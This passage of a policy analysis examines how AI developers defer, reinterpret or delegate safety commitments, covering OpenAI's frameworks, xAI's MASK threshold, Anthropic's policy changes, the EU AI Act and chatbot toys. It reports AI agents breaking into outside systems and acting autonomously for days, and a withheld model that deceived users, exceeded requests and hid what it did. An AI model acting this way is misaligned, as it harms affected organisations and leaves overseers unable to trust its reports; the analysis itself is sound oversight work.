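The FDA has sensible reasons for deferring many studies in children. Adults would otherwise have to wait for a drug that is ready for them, and testing it on children is safer once more is known about how it affects adults. AI developers can similarly argue that holding back a useful model for months denies people its benefits, and that some safety work depends on seeing how people use it.

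Testing also has limits that more laboratory time would not remove. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, says tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, adds that testing AI agents one at a time doesn't always predict what they will do together, because group size can change the outcome. Some problems caused by agents interacting may appear only when many are in use.

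One such problem arose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based partly on that incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI could hardly have designed that test without the incident, but the incident harmed Hugging Face.

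Developers stage deployments, starting with fewer users, to learn such lessons with less harm. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days may be enough to find common faults, but probably not rare ones.

So the case for deferral is strong in some circumstances, and the question is how to tell these from the others. One possible test has four conditions:

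- The developer discloses the gap on release day.
- A named person or team has to close it by a stated date.
- Until then, the developer limits who can use the model, or what they can do with it, so that fewer people are exposed to the gap.
- Missing the date has an automatic consequence.

The last condition addresses time inconsistency. Suppose Halden announces that its head of safeguards will have the language filter working by 14 April, and that the model will stop answering biology questions on that date if the filter isn't ready. If losing those answers would cost Halden $2 million a week, missing the deadline by two weeks would cost $4 million, more than the $3 million needed to finish the work. Halden would bear that loss without anyone having to notice the failure or bring a case, so q is close to one.

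| Deferred work | Gap disclosed | Owner and date | Exposure limited | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's three safeguards | Yes, near the back of its report | Neither | No | None |
| OpenAI's card for Deep Research | Yes | No date, but due at the wider launch | Partly, to Pro subscribers | The wider launch had to wait |
| Drug studies in children | Yes, in a public database | Both | On paper | None |
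| ASL-3 protections, under Anthropic's 2025 policy | To the board and the Trust | Owners but no date | Yes | Withdrawal of the model, if interim measures were inadequate |

The studies in children nearly meet the conditions, but they fail the third in practice because doctors often prescribe such drugs to children even when the label doesn't cover them. A limit on exposure has to work given how people actually use the product.

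Anthropic's 2025 policy takes a better approach. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic couldn't put in place immediately, the company could use quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. If the substitutes were not good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model until the ASL-3 protections were ready. The main weaknesses are that the company only had to act "promptly" and that its own chief executive and safety officer decided whether a substitute was adequate.

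That weakness affects any consequence a developer imposes on itself. Halden's managers could cancel the switch-off on 13 April, just as Anthropic removed the consequence attached to its 2023 promise. Writing the switch-off into customers' contracts or giving a regulator the decision would make it harder to cancel. But regulators can be lenient too. By 2023 the FDA had granted more than 700 extensions for studies in children.

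### The model OpenAI held back

By contrast, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not tell people about things it had done or failed to do.

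OpenAI could have released the model on time and promised a fix, but that would have been hard to justify because this fault makes exposure difficult to limit. Users and monitors rely partly on a model's own account of its actions, and Barez points out that oversight becomes much harder when that account is inaccurate. OpenAI would also have had trouble naming a date for the fix. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its instructions can become lazy and give up when it meets an obstacle, so engineers could not simply add a filter later.

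Holding the model back probably cost OpenAI less than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier in September, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that a better version would have earned. A missed safety problem would also have been unusually damaging that month, after the company admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites. The decision shows that a safety check before release can stop a major product, at least under these conditions. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if it found the same fault in a model customers were already using.

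Outside experts welcomed the decision, but several wanted someone other than the company to make such judgments. Barez called for independent oversight and noted that OpenAI had not explained publicly what it meant by staying within scope. Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, has a section on "Blocker Deception", a related fault, so outsiders can at least see how the company tested for it.

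Outside testers also found a gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards early enough for OpenAI to fix it before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone evade screening meant to prevent the misuse of biology. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused, although earlier models had refused. The complete product refused every time, so the model's own refusals were only a backup, and a developer in a hurry might easily have left them for a later update. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. In that time, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test, and it released the model four days after the report.

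## Requirements narrowed or rewritten before they apply

OpenAI fixed the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before it released the model. A developer that finds a gap that late could instead decide that its own rules don't require a fix.

Suppose Halden's framework requires its filter for dangerous biology questions to work "in all supported languages" before release. Two weeks before the planned release on 3 March, the filter works only in English. Halden could decide that "supported" languages are only those it has translated its help pages into, and it hasn't translated them into any. It could accept the broader meaning but announce that the rule doesn't cover this model, because most of the customers are professional laboratories. Or it could delete the requirement and publish its reasons. In each case, Halden releases the model on time with a filter that works only in English, and states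 that it follows its framework.

A narrow reading or an exemption doesn't change the framework's text, so people who read it will still expect the filter to work in French. Deleting the requirement is more like a government raising its deficit limit. If a country with a deficit of 3.8% of GDP raises its limit from 3% to 4%, it still reports 3.8%, and voters can see the new limit. If it had used a gimmick instead, it would have reported a deficit of 2.9%.

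### An unclear clause: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests, which cover competition puzzles, flaws in real web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It gave the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High threshold.

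OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a table that describes the risk at each threshold and lists the corresponding safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the list includes safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or evading their monitoring. The clause therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, although much of the public argument treated it as a condition for the launch.

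OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but not in real time. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report for internal use. It also added a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that the model was that autonomous.

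The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the case "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company write its own plan, which it may change, and not violate it or lie about it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

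The text supports OpenAI's reading more than its critics acknowledge. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table, in the column that describes the risk. That risk is that an autonomous model could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. No other risk in that row calls for misalignment safeguards, so they might be required only when a model has that autonomy. The doubt also predates this launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, concluded that High hacking ability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards.

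But the safeguards column contains no such condition. A second table's entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is rated High in any area. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that requirement.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model lacked autonomy, and its evidence for that was thin. It had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on its own experts' judgment and on substitutes such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Outside evidence was mixed. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an external security test, the model completed none of the full attack scenarios and repeatedly lost track of what it was doing between stages. But in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the model was still producing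 new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI couldn't rule out High hacking ability, so it assumed the model had it. It also had no reliable way to rule out autonomy, yet it assumed the model fell short there. The evidence for hacking ability was stronger, since the model had passed every hacking test, while OpenAI's substitute tests suggested that it wasn't very autonomous. Still, if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the safeguards would have been due even on its own reading of the clause.

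Whichever reading is right, the safeguards became something OpenAI planned to do. The company wrote that it was "accelerating" work on internal monitoring, tests for misalignment and ways to measure autonomy, but gave no dates.

### What happened after the complaint

In February, a representative of California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding on the complaint has become public. A more serious event followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In August, the attorney general opened a formal investigation of the break-in, and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

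The break-in also revived the February dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI needed the kind of protections that it had still been building in February, five months earlier. But the incident involved later models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

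OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A safeguard that takes this much computing power gives a developer a strong reason to prefer a narrower reading of any clause requiring it, perhaps without noticing the preference.

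In February, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in a future version of the framework. In August, it still described the revision as future work.

By then, OpenAI faced a stricter clause in the framework. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that level requires. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and left its largest planned run on hold. But it let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls that it was still introducing.

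This may satisfy the clause, if the new controls amount to the standard that the framework had left undefined. But outsiders had no earlier text to compare them with, because OpenAI was writing the standard while already applying it. On 28 September, when GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for weeks, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

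### An exempt product: xAI and the MASK test

A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project. The test uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then raises the same matter in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie.

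One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company justified the release by saying that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

This argument has some merit, because MASK measures what a model tells people under pressure, and a coding tool is used mostly for writing and editing code. But programmers also rely on such a tool to report accurately on its own work, such as whether the software passed its tests. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own than for those that only chat.

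The timing makes the exemption harder to defend. If xAI believed the test was unsuitable for coding models, it could have said so in the framework a week earlier. It raised the exemption only for a model that needed it, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI was responding to a flaw in the test or to the model's score. The exemption also has no obvious limit, so the next coding model could lie 90% of the time without breaking the rule.

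A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but if the model was "just below the threshold", as the same article puts it, 49% must be the share of lies. A model that was honest 49% of the time and never dodged a question would have lied 51% of the time and failed.

On that reading, xAI narrowly kept to its rule. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance could move a result of 49% by about three percentage points in either direction, so a second run might have put the model over the limit. Many results just under a limit would be suspicious, but one isn't.

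### A changed policy: Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause if a model reached a certain level of ability and the matching safeguards weren't in place. Anthropic also had to describe the safeguards for the next level in advance. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now sets out its planned safety work in a roadmap and its view of the remaining risks in periodic reports.

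A rule like Anthropic's old one and a roadmap differ mainly in what happens when work is late. If Halden's monitoring system slips by 13 weeks under the rule, the release and its revenue have to wait. Under a roadmap, Halden releases the model, moves the date for the monitoring system and explains why in its next report, which can describe the gap candidly without closing it.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has explained why Anthropic changed it. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the abilities in question. A test showing that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced Anthropic to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors kept building. Everyone involved therefore had a reason to hope for a low result and to interpret an unclear one as low.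 Karnofsky doesn't believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

His account closely fits the model of the finance ministry, in which a harsher penalty for openly exceeding the limit led the government to hide more. In the same model, if the penalty disappears (β is zero), the government hides nothing but borrows everything it wants. In the starting case, its true deficit would rise from 4.11% of GDP to 5%, all of it reported. For Halden, the equivalent would be to disclose two months of unfinished safety work and finish none of it before release, instead of finishing about 0.9 months and hiding most of the rest.

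So Karnofsky may be right that the old policy put pressure on the tests, and Anthropic may report more honestly without it. That doesn't mean more of the safety work will be done on time. In practice β won't fall to zero, because a company that publishes an alarming report still has to face its customers, its staff and the press.

Anthropic's other reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* summarizes the argument, if Anthropic alone held to stricter rules, it would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. Some supporters of the original policy had hoped that governments would back such rules with law, but political support for slowing AI down has been weaker than they expected.

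The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, replies that this reasoning reinforces itself, because looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and suppliers of computing power behind very expensive training runs wouldn't tolerate commitments that cut into returns, even at a company founded out of concern for safety.

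The competitive argument is hard to dismiss for a company that is behind or level with its rivals. It is weaker for one that is ahead, which could slow down for a while without losing its place. The argument also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, because it already had competitors. The difference since then seems to be that keeping the promise became more likely to require a sacrifice.

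Still, Anthropic made this change publicly, and critics could respond within days. The change removed a bigger promise than OpenAI's note deep inside a system card did, but it was much less like a gimmick.

### A separate document for the law

The public change to Anthropic's policy also mattered less legally than it might have, because the company used a different document to comply with SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new requirements instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic's promise to pause was never enforceable under California's law, and dropping it in February broke no legal duty.

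OpenAI did something similar with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The document serves as both the company's framework under the California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two documents use almost the same cybersecurity thresholds but attach different consequences to them.

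| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | "High" | "Tier 2", in nearly the same words |
| Safeguards against misuse at that level | A defined standard, before outside release | "Appropriate" measures that bring risk down to an acceptable level |
| Safeguards against misalignment at that level | A defined standard, for large-scale internal use | None specified |
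| Model can attack well-defended systems without human help | "Critical": halt development until standards exist | "Tier 3": no separate consequence |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that models evade oversight |

The newer document has no equivalent of the clause at the center of the February complaint. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, the Midas Project would have a harder time arguing that the missing safeguards broke the law. This may explain why Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding in February but called the *Preparedness Framework* voluntary in July.

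The *Frontier Governance Framework* does commit OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. It also appears to have already led to at least one dispute about what OpenAI must publish. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, one of the four risks that the new framework covers.

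A company can have good reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI says its older framework is meant to advance the science and reflect evolving practice, and doesn't depend on legal definitions such as a threshold for computing power. If every sentence in such a document could lead to a fine, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and the public would lose a useful description of the company's aims. Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing what frameworks contain, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to settle on the best standards.

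But the same reasoning shows how the law rewards vagueness. Suppose Halden's framework contains 40 promises specific enough to check, and Halden has a 5% chance of missing each one. It will miss two on average, which could cost it $2 million if California found both and imposed the maximum fine each time. If Halden replaces the document with one that has only four such promises, the expected fine falls to $200,000, even though its engineers do the same safety work.

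### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much developers had committed to doing. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

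Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table below is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

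The benchmark behind these scores comes from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues. Campos also co-wrote this study, so SaferAI was partly grading companies against its own ideal. The benchmark also compares a young field with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The study scores what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, so a company with a low score could have excellent safeguards that it never promised. Anthropic's 34% also predates version 3.0.

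The wording of the promises is more useful for detecting deferral than the total scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Such a promise is hard to break on release day because work in progress fulfills it. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, typically because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

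Detailed promises got companies into trouble. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI because OpenAI's table named a specific safeguard, and critics could challenge xAI because its framework contained a number. They would have had much less to challenge in a framework full of "may consider". Companies with low scores may therefore have few visible breaches, so counting breaches is a poor way to compare companies.

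Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argue that when a company publishes neither a list of changes nor its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. The laws in California and New York now require a justification for material changes, which should help when a company edits its framework. They will help less when a framework measures risk relative to competitors, because its requirements can weaken without an edit. If rivals relax their safeguards, the same release can look less risky by comparison.

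## Safety work passed to deployers and users

A developer can also keep a requirement but make someone else responsible for meeting it. Halden's biology filter still works only in English. Suppose Halden adds a clause to its contract with the hospital-software firm that makes the firm responsible for screening its own users' requests. Halden can then describe screening in other languages as something customers do in its system card. The work is still due on 3 March, but it is now the responsibility of a firm that writes laboratory software and has never built such a filter.

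The arrangement may still be sensible, because the firm knows its users and Halden doesn't.

### One safeguard, three parties

A technician in a French hospital types a question about making a bacterium resistant to antibiotics. The firm's software sends the question to Halden's model and returns the model's answer.

Only Halden can train the model to refuse. It can also filter every request that reaches its servers, and it pays for both. Outside testers may check the result before release, as SecureBio did for OpenAI. But all the firm's requests arrive under one account, so Halden may see 4,000 technicians as a single customer. If one technician splits a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking parts, Halden may not notice that the parts belong together.

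The firm is better placed to notice because it knows each user's name and hospital. It can also suspend an account or limit the tool to questions about test results. But it can't retrain Halden's model, and it may not know which questions the model answers when it shouldn't. The firm has to pay for any screening it adds. Halden is the outsider best placed to check that screening, but it doesn't want to lose the firm as a customer.

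The firm's own terms probably also pass some safety work on to the technician, such as checking the answers. This takes technicians time, and their hospital may not check that they do it. They can catch wrong answers, but a user who wants a dangerous answer won't report getting one.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, described a way to combine what the developer and the deployer know. A customer can label each request with a code for the end user who made it, so OpenAI can see which requests come from the same person. OpenAI planned to recommend the codes to customers whose traffic repeatedly contained harmful biology requests, and said it might cut off those who declined. Compliance is unusually easy to check because each request either has a code or doesn't.

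Screening in two places can work much better than screening in one. Suppose Halden's filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and the firm's filter also misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both. If the firm instead uses a filter that Halden supplies, the two filters will probably miss mostly the same requests, and close to 10% will still get through. If each company assumes that the other is doing the screening, neither screens and every dangerous request gets through.

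### What developers ask of their customers

OpenAI lets business customers build its models into their own applications and offer these to end users, but customers who do so take on duties. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, contain several such duties, as do Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and *Child safety guidance for developers*.

| Document | Work passed on | Operative words | Does the developer check? |
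|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Expert review of medical, legal, hiring and similar recommendations | A qualified person "must meaningfully review" them | It monitors use, but can't see the review |
| Anthropic, child safety guidance | Protection against abuse by the customer's own users | "You are responsible for implementing appropriate safeguards" | It monitors use for violations |
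| OpenAI, agents | Supervising an AI agent | "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences" | The clause mentions no check |
| OpenAI, outside apps | Deciding whether an app is safe to connect | Don't add one "unless you know and trust" it | It may review apps, with "no obligation" to |

A developer can check whether customers obey a ban more easily than whether they take a required safety step. If a customer asks for malware, the request passes through Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic can block it or suspend the customer. But if a hospital's AI tool recommends a change of medication, a doctor has to review the recommendation after it has left those systems, and Anthropic can't tell from its traffic whether the doctor read it.

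Anthropic's business terms of January 2024, since replaced, obliged customers to answer "reasonable requests for information", so Anthropic could ask them for records. Customers also had to use "reasonable efforts" to make their own users follow the rules. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, its contract for schools, are stricter about users' conduct, because both the customer and its users may use the service only in compliance with the policy. A school that made reasonable efforts but whose users still broke the rules would have met the 2024 requirement but could be in breach of the *K12 Terms*. The contracts cover different customers, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has tightened its terms generally.

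Safety tools are often optional. OpenAI gives developers moderation tools "so they can support their end users", and Anthropic lists outside suppliers of detection software but doesn't require customers to use them. OpenAI does give business customers a financial reason to leave its tools on, because it promises to protect them from claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" its relevant safety features. The promise doesn't cover claims from people injured after following bad advice, so it gives a hospital-software firm little reason to build a biology filter. OpenAI also excludes previews and beta versions from any such protection, so customers bear more of the risk when they use its least tested products.

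For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic does more of the safety work itself. It blocks some outputs in real time, and customers with a legitimate need for looser limits in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply to a verification program. This program is close to the identity check that Halden promised and didn't deliver. Under its policy, Anthropic mostly passes on work that depends on the setting, such as having a lawyer read legal advice before a client gets it.

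### Openly published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these options. The user runs the model on their own computers, so the developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to suspend.

In the model card for Llama 4, an open-weight model from April 2025, Meta tells users that such models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and need additional guardrails. Meta offers some for free, including Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. OpenAI gave similar advice in its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, warning that developers might have to add safeguards to reproduce the protections it runs on its hosted models. A hospital that downloads gpt-oss instead of using OpenAI's hosted service therefore has to supply its own filters in place of OpenAI's.

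Neither company can check whether users follow this advice. Someone who wants to use the model to cause harm will ignore it, and can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. A hospital may not want to send patients' data to another company, and outside researchers can study a model much more closely with the weights. The developer can also do some of the safety work in advance. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold. This seems the right way to test an open-weight model, because it doesn't rely on users to add safeguards.

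Counting users' guardrails toward a commitment would be harder to justify. If Halden published its weights and claimed that the risk was acceptable because deployers would add a filter, the claim would hold only for deployers who added one.

### Who owes what under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. Halden is the provider of the model. The hospital-software firm is the provider of an AI system, rather than a deployer, because it sells a finished tool under its own name. The hospital that uses the tool is the deployer.

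The heaviest duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, access to essential services and some regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the current dates for these duties.

| Role | In the hospital example | Main duties | Information to pass on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Halden | Document the model. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce severe risks | The model's abilities and limits, to companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
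| Provider of a high-risk system | The software firm | Manage risks, test the tool and make human oversight possible | Instructions for the hospital, covering accuracy, known risks and oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The hospital | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the tool and keep its logs | Risks and serious incidents, to the provider and the authorities | The same dates |
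| Company that takes over a system | A hospital group that sells the tool under its own name | The system provider's duties | The same instructions. The original provider must normally help | The same dates |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, describes three ways a company can end up in the last row. It can put its own brand on someone else's system, modify the system substantially, or use it for a high-risk purpose. A deployer could do the third without realizing it had taken on new duties.

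The stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU postponed that deadline by 16 months in a regulation that took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. The EU published the new date in its official journal, so this is a change of policy and not a hidden deferral. Halden must already tell the firm about the model's limits, which should include a filter that fails in French. But because of the delay, the firm won't have a matching duty under the Act's high-risk rules until the end of 2027 at the earliest, although laws on medical devices may already require it to test the tool.

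Some smaller duties already apply. Since 2 December 2026, for example, providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to meet the Act's rule on marking that output as artificial, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* sets out. (AKOS is Slovenia's communications regulator.)

The original provider's duty to help doesn't apply if it has clearly specified that its system is not for high-risk uses and someone turns the system to such a use anyway. In its service terms, OpenAI tells customers that it doesn't intend its products for diagnosing or treating illness. One sentence like this might release a company from the duty, though OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, which could make the exclusion harder to rely on. A model provider would still owe basic information about the model.

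The rules leave a larger gap for people who modify a model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if the retraining uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Halden's model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be about 3 × 10²⁵. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it will almost never take on a model provider's duties.

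### The talking teddy bear

A dispute over a toy shows what can happen when a developer and a deployer split the safety work. In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of four chatbot toys in *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). The bear explained how to light matches and talked at length about sex.

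OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies". FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*.

OpenAI held that toymakers who use its models have to "keep minors safe". Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* quotes PIRG's response that AI companies are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". In March 2026, PIRG had tested how five AI companies vet developers by signing up with each one. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear on three of the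 platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs automated filters called classifiers to help stop its services from harming minors. Google bans its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models.

FoloToy deserves much of the blame, because it knew it was selling to children and could have tested the bear by talking to it. But PIRG's criticism of the developers is hard to answer. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, yet it let toymakers put the same technology in toys for them. Asking each new customer whether the product is for children would take almost no effort. A customer could lie, but the developer could at least check the products of those who answered honestly.

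It is also unclear whether the suspension worked. FoloToy later claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened another account under a different name.

The later history of these toys is some of the best recent evidence on whether deployers can do safety work. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and that FoloToy's bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A small company can apparently fix such a problem, although outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from FoloToy and how much from the model it was using.

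Another toymaker, Alilo, did worse. After PIRG's 2025 tests, it promised a "rigorous and detailed" review, but a year later its plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as three, again gave sexually explicit answers. A stuffed panda from GoLabs gave testers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

The longer a conversation runs, the more likely a filter is to fail at least once, even if its accuracy stays the same. If it stops 99% of unsuitable answers and a child's questions would produce ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With fifty, it is about 40%. A toymaker that tries each awkward question only once could therefore think its product is much safer than it is.

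Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates media and technology for families, found that 27% of the AI toy outputs it tested were unsuitable for children, despite the makers' own guardrails. Families can't easily compensate for this because they know too little about the toys. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter in which campaigners complained that toy companies don't disclose enough about which models they use, how they tested the products or what guardrails they added.

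These tests show that some deployers fail, but not why. Alilo may have lacked the skill, the information or the willingness to spend more. Toymakers are also a poor guide to how banks or hospitals would do, since those have compliance departments and their own regulators. The harms in these tests are also much smaller than the ones in developers' safety frameworks, so a developer might supervise a customer far more closely if the danger were a biological weapon.

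### When delegation is sound

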